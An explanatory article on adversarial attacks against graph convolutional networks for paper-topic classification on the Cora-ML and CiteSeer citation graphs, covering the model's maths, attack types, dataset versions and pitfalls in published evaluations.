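# Adversarial robustness of node classification on the Cora-ML and CiteSeer citation graphs

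## Labelling papers from their citations and words

Cora-ML and CiteSeer are two small public graphs of scientific papers. They record each paper's topic, the papers it cites or is cited by, and which words from a fixed vocabulary it contains. Researchers use the graphs to test node classification, the task of predicting each node's class, which here is a paper's topic. Since 2018, researchers have also used them to measure adversarial robustness, which is how accurate the predictions remain when someone deliberately alters a few citations or words.

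### The task and the model

The input consists of two matrices. The adjacency matrix A has one row and one column per paper, with a 1 where a citation links two papers and a 0 elsewhere. The word matrix X has one row per paper and one column per word, with a 1 where the word occurs in the paper (for Cora-ML, in its abstract). Citations have a direction, but Kipf and Welling (2016) ignored it in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, and attack studies have mostly done the same. This makes A symmetric, so adding one citation changes two of its entries.

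Kipf and Welling trained on only 20 labelled papers per topic, which comes to 140 of the 2,708 papers in Cora (a different dataset from the related Cora-ML) and 120 of the 3,327 in CiteSeer. This training is semi-supervised because it uses the labels of a few papers and the words and citations of all of them. It is also transductive, meaning that the papers to be labelled are already in the graph during training. In inductive training, the test papers join the graph only afterwards.

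Kipf and Welling's model is the graph convolutional network, or GCN, and much of the attack literature takes it as the thing to break. With two layers it computes

Z = softmax( Â ReLU( Â X W₁ ) W₂ )

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The product Â X replaces each paper's row of words with a weighted sum of that row and the rows of the papers linked to it. W₁, a matrix of learned weights, condenses each new row into a short list of numbers (16 per paper in Kipf and Welling's citation experiments), and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. The second Â mixes these lists across links again, W₂ turns them into one score per topic, and softmax rescales each paper's scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Row v of Z holds the topic probabilities for paper v. Training adjusts W₁ and W₂ to make −Σ ln Z(v, topic of v) small, summed over only the labelled papers. The words of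 unlabelled papers still affect this sum through Â.

To build Â, one first links every paper to itself, so that its own words count. Each link between papers i and j then gets the weight 1/√(dᵢdⱼ), where dᵢ is the number of links of paper i, self-link included, and pairs without a link get 0. Suppose paper P has links to Q and R, that Q has no other links, and that R has two more. With a vocabulary of two words, one step for P looks like this:

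| Paper | Links, with self-link | Weight in P's sum | "bayesian" | "inference" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 1/√(3·3) = 0.333 | 0 | 1 |
| Q | 2 | 1/√(3·2) = 0.408 | 1 | 1 |
| R | 4 | 1/√(3·4) = 0.289 | 1 | 0 |
| P after the step | | | 0.697 | 0.742 |

P does not contain the word "bayesian", yet after one step its entry for that word is nearly as large as its entry for the word it does contain. (The step is commonly called averaging, although the weights add up to 1.03 rather than 1.) If someone adds a false citation between P and a paper S, which contains only the word "theorem" and had one link before, P's count rises to four and its older weights shrink. "Bayesian" and "inference" therefore both drop to 0.604, and "theorem" appears at 0.289.

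### What the citations add

Averaging helps only if linked papers tend to be about the same thing. This tendency is called homophily, and *Beyond Homophily in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) measures it as the fraction of a graph's edges that join two nodes of the same class. A value near 1 means strong homophily, while a value near 0 means the graph is heterophilous, with most links between different classes. *Is Homophily a Necessity for Graph Neural Networks?* (2021) gives 0.5 as the usual lower limit for calling a graph highly homophilous, which is well above the value of about 0.14 expected if links were placed at random among seven topics of equal size.

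A single ratio for the whole graph hides a good deal of variation between nodes, so *On Performance Discrepancies Across Local Homophily Levels in Graph Neural Networks* (2023) also defines a local ratio, the share of a node's links that lead to its own class. The local ratio is often more useful for studying attacks, because a GCN's prediction for a paper depends on a small neighbourhood. An attacker who adds citations to a paper from several papers on other topics barely changes the global ratio but can sharply lower the local one.

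Same-topic neighbours make classification easier because one abstract contains only a small part of its topic's vocabulary, and its neighbours supply more. After averaging, two papers on the same topic look more alike than their own words would suggest. In *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning*, Li, Han and Wu (2018) identified this averaging as a form of Laplacian smoothing, an older technique that pulls each point towards its neighbours, and argued that it is the main reason GCNs work. They also proved that smoothing can go too far, because after very many repetitions all papers in a connected part of the graph end up with the same features, up to a factor that depends on their number of links. Kipf and Welling got their best results with two or three layers.

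Deleting both copies of Â from the formula removes the averaging and leaves softmax(ReLU(X W₁) W₂), an ordinary neural network, called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), that classifies each paper from its words alone. Li and colleagues compared networks with and without averaging on Cora, using 20 labels per topic. A one-layer words-only network classified 53.1% of test papers correctly, and putting a single averaging step in front of it raised that to 70.8%. With two layers, accuracy was 55.9% without averaging and 79.8% with it.

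Kipf and Welling also report scores for label propagation, a method that ignores words and spreads the known labels step by step along the links. They took these scores from an earlier paper with the same data splits. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026) describes label propagation as a simple but effective baseline.

| Input | Method | Cora, % correct | CiteSeer, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
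| Words only | MLP | 55.1 | 46.5 |
| Citations only | Label propagation | 68.0 | 45.3 |
| Both | GCN | 81.5 | 70.3 |

On CiteSeer, a model that uses only citations or only words labels fewer than half the papers correctly, while one that uses both labels 70% correctly. These gaps were measured with very few labelled papers for training, and an MLP trained on more would probably come closer to the GCN.

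The MLP also matters for robustness because its predictions do not depend on A, so no change to the citations can alter them. Its accuracy is therefore a rough minimum for a GCN, which would do better to ignore the citations if it scored lower. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025) note in *EvA* that adding or removing a few edges can make a graph neural network (the family of models that includes the GCN) less accurate than an MLP.

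In 2018 it was not known whether pooling evidence from several papers would make a classifier more or less robust to attack. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018), the first study of such attacks on graphs with node features, gave a reason to expect each outcome. Pooling might make a prediction steadier than one based on a single paper. But it also carries a manipulated paper's content into the predictions for other papers, so damage might spread.

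The worked example illustrates the first possibility. If P had started with 99 links instead of two, the false citation to S would have had a weight of 0.057 rather than 0.289. Few papers in these graphs have enough links to weaken a false citation that much. In the versions that Zügner and colleagues used, the average paper has fewer than six links in Cora-ML and fewer than four in CiteSeer.

### Kinds of attack

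A perturbation is a single change to the graph, such as adding or removing an edge, or switching a word on or off. The budget is the largest number of perturbations the attacker may make. Attacks also differ in aim, access, timing and knowledge, and a robustness figure is hard to interpret without knowing all four.

A targeted attack is meant to change the prediction for one chosen paper. A whole-graph attack, also called "untargeted" or "global", is meant to lower accuracy over all test papers with one set of changes. A targeted attack can be direct or indirect. A direct attack changes the target's own links or words, while an indirect attack changes only other papers and relies on the averaging to carry the effect to the target. Zügner and colleagues call these other papers influencers and compare them to accounts that a fraudster has hijacked to affect an account outside his control.

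Evasion and poisoning attacks differ in when the attacker changes the graph. In an evasion attack, the model trains on the clean graph, and the attacker then changes the graph on which it makes predictions, while its weights stay fixed. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the graph before the model trains on it. Jin, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, write both as one optimisation problem. The attacker looks for a perturbed graph Ĝ on which a model with weights θ* does badly, where θ* comes from training on a graph G′. G′ is the clean graph in evasion and Ĝ in poisoning. Poisoning is harder to solve because every candidate change to the graph also changes the weights.

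Then there is what the attacker knows. Jin and colleagues distinguish three levels:

- With full knowledge ("white-box"), the attacker has the model's weights, the graph, the words and the training labels.
- With partial knowledge ("gray-box"), the attacker has the training data and labels but not the weights.
- With no knowledge of the model ("black-box"), the attacker has neither weights nor training labels. Even here, Jin and colleagues allow access to A and X, and let the attacker query the model for its outputs.

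An attacker who lacks the weights of the model under test (the victim model) can train a stand-in (the surrogate model), find perturbations that fool it, and hope they also fool the victim. Zügner and colleagues did this with a simplified GCN as the surrogate.

Researchers use the labels for these levels inconsistently. Akhondzadeh and colleagues call their attack black-box because it needs the model's outputs but not its gradients. However, its standard objective is the model's accuracy on the attacked papers, which can't be computed without their true topics. An attacker may also know only part of the graph. When Zügner and colleagues restricted their attacker to the part of Cora-ML nearest the target, a direct attack still did significant damage with access to 10% of the graph, while an indirect attack needed about 75%.

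### Why poisoning is the natural case

In the transductive setting, the model trains on the same graph whose papers it labels, so a false citation present at prediction time was normally present during training too. Zügner and colleagues concluded that evasion attacks, common elsewhere in machine learning, are unrealistic here, and that a fair test requires retraining the model on the manipulated graph.

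Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, later found a sharper problem with transductive evasion tests. In these tests, the defender has access to the clean graph during training, including the test papers. A defender can therefore store that graph and, at test time, run any model on the stored copy instead of the attacked graph. The predictions are then the same as on clean data, so the model appears perfectly robust even though it has not improved. Training can introduce less obvious versions of this trick, so a high score on such a test may reflect memory of the clean graph.

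Researchers can avoid this problem in two ways. They can poison the graph before training, so that the model never gets a clean copy. Or they can keep the evasion attack but make the setting inductive by withholding the test papers during training, as Gosch and colleagues and Akhondzadeh and colleagues did.

The choice between evasion and poisoning changes the measured error rate even when the perturbations are identical. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) tested each perturbed graph twice, first with the model's old weights (evasion) and then after retraining (poisoning). With a single change per target, the attack of Zügner and colleagues caused errors on 27.76% of targets under evasion and 32.48% under poisoning, averaged over three citation graphs and four models without defences.

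### Counting the damage

The basic measure for a single paper is the classification margin, which is the model's score for the true topic minus its highest score for any other topic. If a GCN assigns a paper probabilities of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, and the first topic is correct, the margin is 0.35. If an attack shifts the probabilities to 0.30, 0.55 and 0.15, the margin becomes −0.25. A negative margin means the model has misclassified the paper. Margins computed from probabilities lie between −1 and 1, but margins computed from the raw scores before softmax are unbounded, so the two kinds cannot be plotted on the same axis.

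Accuracy under attack is the share of a set of papers that the model still classifies correctly on the perturbed graph, and the misclassification rate is the share it gets wrong. For the same set, the two add up to 100%, so either would be enough if everyone used the same one.

Two studies of the same attack method found very different misclassification rates. Zügner and colleagues report the fraction of targets still classified correctly. For a GCN retrained on Cora-ML, that fraction fell from 0.90 on the clean graph to 0.01 after their direct attack, which means 99% of targets were misclassified. Ngo and colleagues, also using poisoning, report a misclassification rate of 33.47% on Cora. Most of the difference probably comes from the number of changes allowed. Zügner and colleagues allowed as many changes as the target had links, plus two, while the figure from Ngo and colleagues is for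 one change. The two studies also chose their targets differently and used different versions of the graph.

As a baseline, Zügner and colleagues used the direct attack's budget to link each target to randomly chosen papers on other topics. This left fewer than half of each target's links within its own topic, even if all of them had been there before. The GCN still classified 61% of the targets correctly in Cora-ML and 60% in CiteSeer, the latter down from 88% on the clean graph. Pooling evidence therefore seems to give real protection against random links, but almost none against links that an attacker has chosen with a surrogate.

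Ngo and colleagues describe the step from 27.76% to 32.48% as a "4.72% relative increase", but 4.72 is the difference in percentage points, and the relative increase is 17%. A rate over 40 or 50 chosen targets also measures something different from accuracy over every test paper. A targeted attack can use its whole budget on one paper at a time, whereas a whole-graph attack has to spread one budget over all of them. A model can therefore lose only a few points of accuracy under a whole-graph attack yet misclassify nearly all the chosen targets under a targeted one.

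## Why Cora-ML and CiteSeer are used, and which version to choose

Cora and CiteSeer began as tools for finding computer science papers. *Graph Learning Indexer* (2022), which describes a platform for sharing graph datasets, traces their history. McCallum and colleagues presented Cora in 2000 as an internet portal that sorted papers into a hierarchy of topics and recorded their citations. Giles, Bollacker and Lawrence presented CiteSeer, an automatic citation index, in 1998. In 2003 Lu and Getoor extracted a classification dataset from each collection, and were apparently the first to set the task of predicting a paper's topic from both its words and its links. Sen and colleagues (2008) and Yang, Cohen and Salakhutdinov (2016) later made minor changes to the datasets. The 2016 version, called Planetoid, is the most widely used, although papers usually credit Sen and colleagues.

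Cora-ML is a separate selection of machine learning papers from McCallum's collection. Researchers have confused it with Cora because the names are so similar.

Zou, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Dimensional Reweighting Graph Convolutional Networks*, worked out how the word lists came about. For Cora, Lu and Getoor reduced each word to its stem and kept the stems that occurred at least ten times, which left 1,433. CiteSeer's list has 3,703. Zou and colleagues also counted the papers in each topic:

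| Cora topic | Papers | CiteSeer topic | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 818 | Databases | 701 |
| Probabilistic methods | 426 | Information retrieval | 668 |
| Genetic algorithms | 418 | Agents | 596 |
| Theory | 351 | Machine learning | 590 |
| Case-based reasoning | 298 | Human–computer interaction | 508 |
| Reinforcement learning | 217 | Artificial intelligence | 264 |
| Rule learning | 180 | | |

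Always predicting "neural networks" would give 30% accuracy on Cora, and always predicting "databases" would give 21% on CiteSeer. Some of the boundaries between classes are also debatable, since a CiteSeer paper on machine learning is arguably also about artificial intelligence.

### What makes them convenient to attack

Cora-ML and CiteSeer are used mainly because they are small. Cora-ML's 2,810 papers form about 3.9 million pairs, and each pair is a link that an attacker could add or remove. Storing one score per pair takes about 16 megabytes at four bytes each, so an attacker can score every possible change, make the best one and repeat. A larger citation graph, ogbn-arxiv, has 169,343 papers according to *Towards Understanding Graph Neural Networks* (2022). Those papers form about 14 billion pairs, and one round of scores would take 57 gigabytes.

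This matters most for whole-graph attacks. A direct attack on one paper has to consider only that paper's possible links, which number 2,809 in Cora-ML and about 169,000 in ogbn-arxiv.

The graphs are also sparse, with citations linking only about 0.2% of the possible pairs of papers in Cora-ML. (Published densities need checking. *Pitfalls of Graph Neural Network Evaluation* (Shchur, Mumme and colleagues, 2018) lists 0.0004 for both Cora and CiteSeer, but its printed formula gives 0.0016.) Because a two-layer GCN draws only on a paper's neighbours and their neighbours, a sparse graph leaves few numbers to update after each trial change. Zügner and colleagues use this to speed up their attack. But sparsity also makes attacks look more effective, since four false citations are enough to outnumber the real links of an average CiteSeer paper.

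Homophily here is the share of links that join papers on the same topic. *Beyond Homophily in Graph Neural Networks* gives it as 0.81 for Cora and 0.74 for CiteSeer. Links placed at random would give about 0.18 in both graphs, given the topic sizes above. The Cora values are not for Cora-ML, so anyone who needs the Cora-ML figure would need to compute it on the exact graph they load.

The plain ratio can mislead when one topic is much larger than the rest, because even random links would then often join papers on the same topic. *Graph Learning Indexer* includes a measure that corrects for this:

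ĥ = (1/(C−1)) Σₖ max(0, hₖ − nₖ/N)

Here C is the number of topics, hₖ is the share of topic k's links that stay within the topic, and nₖ/N is the topic's share of all papers. If 80% of the links of neural network papers stayed within the topic, that topic would contribute 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50 to the sum. Rule learning is a much smaller topic, so the same 80% would contribute 0.73.

Homophily matters to attack studies because it makes the links useful for classification, and therefore worth attacking. The GCN's large lead over the MLP on Cora depends on it. In the platform's own benchmark on Texas, a small heterophilous graph of web pages, the MLP scored 78.9% and the GCN only 61.1%. An attack on the links in Texas would therefore prove little, since the MLP does better without using them.

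The word features are also convenient because switching one on or off is an obvious unit of change. Each paper in ogbn-arxiv instead has 128 numerical features, which have no equally obvious unit.

Finally, people use Cora-ML and CiteSeer because earlier studies did. Zügner and colleagues chose them in 2018, and comparing a new attack with theirs requires the same graphs. Many later studies, however, have used different graphs under the same or similar names.

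### Which graph is it?

The table lists the versions most likely to appear in a robustness paper. Many studies keep only the largest connected component, which is the largest set of papers in which a path of citations links every pair.

| Version | Papers | Links | Links per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML, largest component | 2,810 | 7,981 | 5.7 |
| Cora, whole graph | 2,708 | 5,278 | 3.9 |
| Cora, largest component | 2,485 | 5,069 | 4.1 |
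| CiteSeer, whole graph | 3,327 | 4,552 | 2.7 |
| CiteSeer, largest component | 2,110 | 3,757 or 3,668 | 3.6 or 3.5 |

Zügner and colleagues used the largest components of Cora-ML and CiteSeer, and counted 3,757 links in the CiteSeer component. Shchur and colleagues report 3,668 links for a CiteSeer component with the same number of papers. The two studies may have treated mutual citations differently, but the gap is too small to matter much.

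Many papers give 5,429 links for the whole of Cora. Zou and colleagues checked the matrices, removed links from papers to themselves and counted 5,278. They say the wrong number appears in various papers, including Kipf and Welling's. The extra 151 links probably come from pairs of papers that cite each other and were counted twice.

CiteSeer has three common sizes. The largest has 3,327 papers. Some researchers leave out the 15 papers that have no recorded words, only a row of zeros, which gives 3,312. *LLM-Powered Text-Attributed Graph Anomaly Detection via Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning* (2025) uses a version with 3,186, which is also the number of papers for which Zou and colleagues found titles and abstracts in a backup copy. A method built on a language model needs this text.

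The most confusing case is a mislabelled graph in Takahashi (2020), *Indirect Adversarial Attacks via Poisoning Neighbors for Graph Convolutional Networks*. The paper tests an attack on a graph labelled "CORA-ML", following Zügner and colleagues, but the graph has 2,708 papers and 1,433 words, which are Cora's numbers. Its 13,264 "edges" also match Cora, because a GCN links every paper to itself and stores each citation twice. Removing the self-links and halving the rest gives (13,264 − 2,708)/2 = 5,278, exactly the corrected count for Cora. The same calculation for the paper's CiteSeer graph gives 4,536, close to the 4,552 in the table.

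The mix-up also affects the results. Papers have an average of 3.9 links in Cora and 5.7 in Cora-ML, so each neighbour in Cora tends to have more influence on a prediction. This should make attacks through a neighbour somewhat easier, so Takahashi's success rates are not directly comparable with those of Zügner and colleagues.

The choice between the whole graph and its largest component also matters, much more for CiteSeer than for Cora. *Graph Neural Networks Exponentially Lose Expressive Power for Node Classification* (2019) reports 78 components in Cora and 438 in CiteSeer. Keeping only the largest removes 8% of Cora's papers but 37% of CiteSeer's, and the discarded components average fewer than three papers each.

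Using only the largest component changes how hard the task is. Label propagation scored 45.3% on all of CiteSeer, a figure quoted by Kipf and Welling, but 67.8% on the largest component in Shchur and colleagues' tests, with the same number of labels per topic. Known labels cannot spread into a fragment that has none, so removing the fragments probably explains much of the rise. It can't explain all of it, because the MLP, which ignores links, also improved, from 46.5% to 59.1%. The GCN improved only slightly, from 70.3% to 71.9%. Its lead over the better of these two simple methods therefore fell from 24 points to 4, so the advantage of combining words with citations looks much smaller on the version that attack studies use.

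Link prediction, where the task is to guess missing edges, has the same problem. *LPFormer* (2023) notes that some link prediction studies use the largest component and others the whole graph, which makes their published results hard to compare.

### How many papers have labels

Two ways of dividing the papers are common. The Planetoid split, which Kipf and Welling used, has 20 papers per topic for training, 500 papers for validation (choosing settings and deciding when to stop training) and 1,000 for testing. Zügner and colleagues instead divided the papers at random, with 10% for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing, as did Ngo and colleagues in 2026.

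| | 20 per topic | 10/10/80 |
|---|---|---|
| Training papers | 140 in Cora, 120 in CiteSeer | 281 in Cora-ML, 211 in CiteSeer's largest component |
| Balance between topics | equal | roughly follows topic size |
| Test papers | 1,000 | 2,248 and 1,688 |

The 10/10/80 split gives the model nearly twice as many labels, which generally raises clean accuracy. Zou and colleagues used far more labels, with 1,208 training papers on Cora and 1,827 on CiteSeer, and their GCN reached 86.4% and 77.4%, about five and seven points more than Kipf and Welling's. So a defence with 85% clean accuracy on Cora isn't necessarily a better classifier than one with 81%.

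Even when the split sizes are fixed, the choice of labelled papers can change which model performs better. Shchur and colleagues trained several graph neural networks with the same procedure and tuning. On the Planetoid split, the graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, outperformed the GCN by 82.8% to 81.9% on Cora and by 71.0% to 69.5% on CiteSeer. On another random split of the same sizes, the GCN outperformed the GAT by 79.0% to 77.9% on Cora and by 68.6% to 67.7% on CiteSeer.

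"Pitfalls of Graph Neural Network Evaluation" averages results over 100 random splits, with 20 random starting weights for each. The GAT scored 0.3 points higher on Cora and the GCN 0.5 points higher on CiteSeer, with standard deviations between 1.3 and 1.9 points. On this evidence, there is no real difference between the two models on these graphs. A one-point accuracy gain from a defence is also doubtful if it was measured on a single split, because changing only the split moved the GCN's score on Cora by 2.9 points.

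### Errors in the data

Zou and colleagues checked the original records and found duplicate entries in both datasets. In Cora, 32 entries represent only 13 papers. In CiteSeer, 161 entries represent only 80 papers, and some of the copies have different topic labels. A model may therefore be trained on one copy of a paper and tested on another. This affects at most 1.2% of Cora and 4.8% of CiteSeer, but 4.8% is larger than many of the differences that papers report.

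Zou and colleagues also object that a paper's words reveal its topic, which they call an information leak. The name of the topic appears in the title or abstract of 42.3% of Cora papers and 61.8% of CiteSeer papers, including 87.4% of CiteSeer's papers on agents. "Leak" seems too strong, because a paper on genetic algorithms will naturally contain the word "genetic", and a topic classifier should use it. The task also isn't trivial, since an MLP trained with 20 labels per topic still misclassifies about four in ten Cora papers. But the overlap does matter for attacks that change a paper's words, because the topic's name is an obvious choice for an attacker who may delete one word from a paper on agents.

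Some Cora and CiteSeer labels are wrong. Li, Xiong and Hooi (2023), in *GraphCleaner*, built a detector that flags a paper when its label fits badly with its neighbours' labels and with a model's predictions around it. When they checked examples by hand, they found a CiteSeer paper about handwriting in virtual reality labelled as databases, and two Cora papers labelled "theory" and "case-based" that belonged under probabilistic methods. They estimate that at least 6.91% of PubMed, a related graph of diabetes papers, is mislabelled or ambiguous, but the rate in Cora or CiteSeer could be different.

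Wrong labels probably distort whole-graph tests more than targeted ones. Zügner and colleagues attack only papers that the model initially classifies correctly, which excludes many of the mislabelled ones. Accuracy over all test papers includes them, so a model's right answer for a mislabelled paper is counted as wrong.

Cleaned versions exist, but they don't suit every robustness test. Zou and colleagues removed the duplicates but also replaced the binary word features with numerical summaries of the text, so an attack can't switch individual words on or off. Testing such attacks on clean data would require removing the duplicates from the original version.

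### Whether to keep using them

The usual complaint is that researchers have overused these graphs. *Graph Learning Indexer* warns that people can quickly overfit a fixed set of benchmarks, and *Clarify Confused Nodes via Separated Learning* (2023) suggests that the highest published scores on Cora and CiteSeer may reflect such overfitting. For robustness research, the graphs' small size is a more specific concern. Ngo and colleagues point out that most early attacks were tested on graphs with fewer than 5,000 nodes, and that many attacks and defences do not scale to large ones. For example, a method that needs a score for every pair of papers may perform very well on Cora-ML but be unusable on ogbn-arxiv.

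Still, Ngo and colleagues kept Cora and CiteSeer in their benchmark and added PubMed, two heterophilous graphs and one large graph. Small graphs are worth keeping because experiments on them take little compute and so can be repeated many times. Shchur and colleagues trained each model 2,000 times per graph, and Ngo and colleagues ran over 453,000 experiments in all. Few groups could run that many if every graph had 169,343 nodes, and without the repetition it is hard to tell a better method from a lucky split.

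The graphs are also better for exposing weak defences than for confirming strong ones. A defence that fails on Cora-ML is not robust in general, but success there shows only that it works on one sparse, homophilous graph of 2,810 papers. It may behave differently on a larger or denser graph.

For a new test, the largest components of Cora-ML and CiteSeer with a 10/10/80 split are the sensible default, because the results can be compared with those of Zügner and colleagues. Five random splits, the number Ngo and colleagues used, seems a reasonable minimum. The write-up should give the number of papers and the number of links after merging the two directions and dropping self-links, because the graph's name alone doesn't identify it. A claim about graphs in general also needs a test on at least one larger graph.

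## How far a change to one paper reaches

Most papers in the graph have no influence on any one prediction of a two-layer GCN, as long as the model's weights and the citations stay fixed. Knowing which of them do, and how much, saves an attacker a lot of searching. It also helps with checking published results, because rewriting a paper with no influence can't have changed the prediction.

### The hop limit

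A hop is one step along a citation. Each layer of a GCN mixes a paper's numbers with those of its neighbours. By the second layer, the neighbours' numbers already depend on the words of their own neighbours, so in a two-layer GCN the topic scores of a paper v depend on the words of papers at most two hops away. In general, an L-layer GCN uses the words of papers within L hops of v, a region called the receptive field of v. Changing the words of a paper outside this region does not change v's scores.

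Changes to citations reach slightly further than changes to words, because the weight of a link, 1/√(dᵢdⱼ), depends on how many links the papers at each end have. If a paper exactly two hops from v gains a citation to a paper outside the receptive field, the newly cited paper's words still don't affect v's scores. But the two-hop paper now has more links, so its words count for less in those scores (about 11% less if it had three links before).

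### One paper's weight on another

The hop limit gives no information about how much each paper within it matters. To find out, Zügner and colleagues delete the ReLU from the two-layer GCN. The two learned matrices then sit next to each other and merge into one:

Â(Â X W₁)W₂ = Â² X (W₁W₂) = Â² X W

They train this simplified model as their surrogate. They also leave out the softmax when comparing topics, because it never changes which topic scores highest. Written out for one paper v and one topic c, the score is

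score(v, c) = Σᵤ (Â²)ᵥᵤ · (xᵤW)꜀

Here xᵤ is the row of words of paper u, and xᵤW is the list of topic scores that u's words would give on their own. The entry of Â² in row v and column u is the weight of paper u on paper v. A prediction is therefore a weighted vote among the papers within two hops. For each pair of papers, the weight is

(Â²)ᵥᵤ = 1/√(dᵥdᵤ) · Σₖ 1/dₖ

where k runs over every paper with links to both v and u, and each paper counts as linked to itself. More routes between two papers mean more weight, and a route through a paper with many links adds little.

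This makes attacks on words easy to plan. Switching on word i in paper u changes v's score for topic c, relative to its score for its true topic, by (Â²)ᵥᵤ times the difference between the two topics' entries for that word in W. The attacker needs only one multiplication per candidate word. Attacks on citations are harder to plan because they change Â², but Zügner and colleagues derived a formula that updates each entry from its old value and a few link counts, without multiplying the matrices again.

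With the ReLU restored, the hop limit still holds exactly, but the weights become approximate. Xu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks*, define the influence of paper y on paper x as the sum of the absolute derivatives of x's final features with respect to y's input features. They compare it with a random walk that starts at x and at each step chooses with equal probability among the current paper and its neighbours. If every route through the network is equally likely to pass through the ReLUs without being zeroed, y's share of the influence on x equals, on average, the probability that the walk ends at y. This result is for a GCN that takes plain averages, but Kipf and Welling's link weights give nearly the same one. The assumption about ReLUs is a strong simplification, but in the trained GCNs that Xu and colleagues plotted, the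 distribution of influence looked close to that of the walk.

An attacker can use this connection without knowing the model's weights, because a random walk depends only on the citations. Ma, Ding and Mei (2020), in *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, use the connection to choose which papers to attack when the attacker has access to only some of them.

### What one false citation does

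In an example graph, every paper, including the target, has three neighbours, and the citations form a tree, so only one route joins any two papers. Before the attack, the target's own words have a weight of 0.25, those of each neighbour 0.125, and those of each paper two links away 0.0625. The attacker then links the target to paper S, which is on another topic and has three neighbours of its own.

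The target and S now have a count of 5 each (four links plus the self-link), and all other papers still have 4. The weight of S on the target is 1/√25 × (1/5 + 1/5) = 0.080, and the weight of each of S's other neighbours is 1/√20 × 1/5 = 0.045. Together, S and its three other neighbours have a weight of 0.214, out of a total of 1.081 for all papers. The table shows each group's share of the total, both for this target and for one that started with 30 neighbours.

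| Whose words | 3 neighbours, before | 3 neighbours, after | 30 neighbours, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target | 25.0% | 21.3% | 10.1% |
| Its original neighbours | 37.5% | 27.9% | 31.3% |
| Papers two hops away through them | 37.5% | 31.0% | 55.6% |
| S | 0 | 7.4% | 0.8% |
| S's other neighbours | 0 | 12.4% | 2.2% |
| S and its neighbours together | 0 | 19.8% | 3.0% |

One false citation gives the other topic 35% of the vote on a paper with one link, about 20% on a paper with three, and about 3% on a paper with 30. The random walk gives similar figures for the last two cases (20.0% and 2.6%).

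Most of the new influence comes from S's neighbours rather than S. A false citation brings in S's whole neighbourhood, most of which shares S's topic in a homophilous graph. Homophily therefore helps the attacker, although it also makes the GCN accurate.

If all the original papers favour the true topic equally strongly, S and its neighbours, with 20% of the vote, must favour the rival topic about four times as strongly to overturn the result. With 30 neighbours, they would need to favour it 32 times as strongly. Real votes are more divided, and an attacker can search the whole graph for the most damaging S.

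Well-connected papers lose most of this protection when the budget grows with the number of links. Zügner and colleagues set the budget at the target's number of links plus two. Five false citations of the same kind would then give the other topic 53% of the vote on the paper with three links, and 32 would give it 49% on the paper with 30. This fits their finding that well-connected papers are only slightly harder to attack.

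A false citation has less effect if the attacker links S to one of the target's neighbours instead of to the target. S is then two hops from the target and supplies 4.6% of the vote, and its own neighbours are out of range. This helps to explain why indirect attacks are weaker than direct ones.

### Two ways past the limit

An attacker who can add citations isn't bound by the original distances, because the hop limit applies to the graph after the attack. In the example, S could have been ten hops from the target, or in a separate component, before the false citation made it a neighbour.

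Dai, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*, allow edge changes only between nodes that were already within b hops of each other. They give the example of a friendship network, where a new link between two people with no friend in common would look suspicious. With b = 2, the attacker can add a citation only between papers that share a neighbour. In a homophilous graph, many of these pairs are on the same topic, so the rule probably removes many of the most harmful choices.

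The other way past the limit is poisoning, because every prediction uses the same weights. A change within two hops of a labelled paper can alter the weights that the model learns, and the new weights then apply to papers anywhere in the graph. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, make this explicit by writing each training step as

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − α ∇L(θₜ, G)

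where θₜ stands for the weights after t steps, L for the training loss, G for the graph and α for the step size. Since G appears in every step, the final weights depend on it. The effect of a change on the attacker's goal is then the sum of its effect with the weights held fixed, which obeys the hop limit, and its effect through the weights, which doesn't.

In a poisoning attack, a changed word more than two hops from every labelled paper doesn't enter the training loss. It could still affect the weights indirectly, for example by changing a validation score that decides when training stops. The 10/10/80 split labels a tenth of the papers for training, so probably few papers in Cora-ML are that far from a labelled one.

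### Deeper models and PageRank

Each extra layer extends the receptive field by one hop. In the tree from the example, a paper has 9 others within two hops, 21 within three and 45 within four. But the weight of each paper at the farthest hop falls from 0.0625 in a two-layer model to 0.016 with three layers and 0.004 with four. In a deeper model, an attacker can therefore choose from more papers to change, but the most distant ones have less effect.

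The same number of layers also reaches further in some parts of a graph than in others. Xu and colleagues point out that in a densely connected region, a random walk spreads almost evenly after a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the region's size. After that many steps, every paper in the region has nearly the same influence on every other. The walk spreads much more slowly in a tree-like region. In citation graphs, many papers have few links and a few hubs have many, so two targets in the same graph can have receptive fields of very different sizes.

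Some models remove the fixed hop limit by using personalised PageRank, a variant of the algorithm that Google first used to rank web pages. They compute topic scores from each paper's words and then spread the scores with the matrix

α Σₖ (1 − α)ᵏ Âᵏ, for k = 0, 1, 2, …

The number α, often 0.1, acts as the probability that a random walk jumps back to its starting paper at each step. With α = 0.1, the terms beyond k = 2 make up 73% of the total coefficient, because 0.9³ ≈ 0.73. Papers more than two hops away have a smaller share, since many long walks end near where they began. Still, every paper in the same connected component has some influence on the target. Programs that stop the sum after ten terms limit this influence to about ten hops, which covers much of a small graph.

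### Changing words several hops away

A paper at the edge of the receptive field has some influence, but it may be too weak to exploit. Takahashi tested this with an attack called PoisonProbe, which changes the words of one paper to push a different paper into a topic of the attacker's choice. It leaves all citations alone and looks for new word values x′ that minimise

‖x − x′‖ + λ · max(0, best score of any other topic − score of the chosen topic)

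The first term keeps the change small, and the second falls to zero once the chosen topic has the highest score. PoisonProbe runs for nine rounds of up to 1,000 steps each, lowering λ after a success to search for a smaller change and raising it after a failure. Despite its name, it is an evasion attack, because it never retrains the model.

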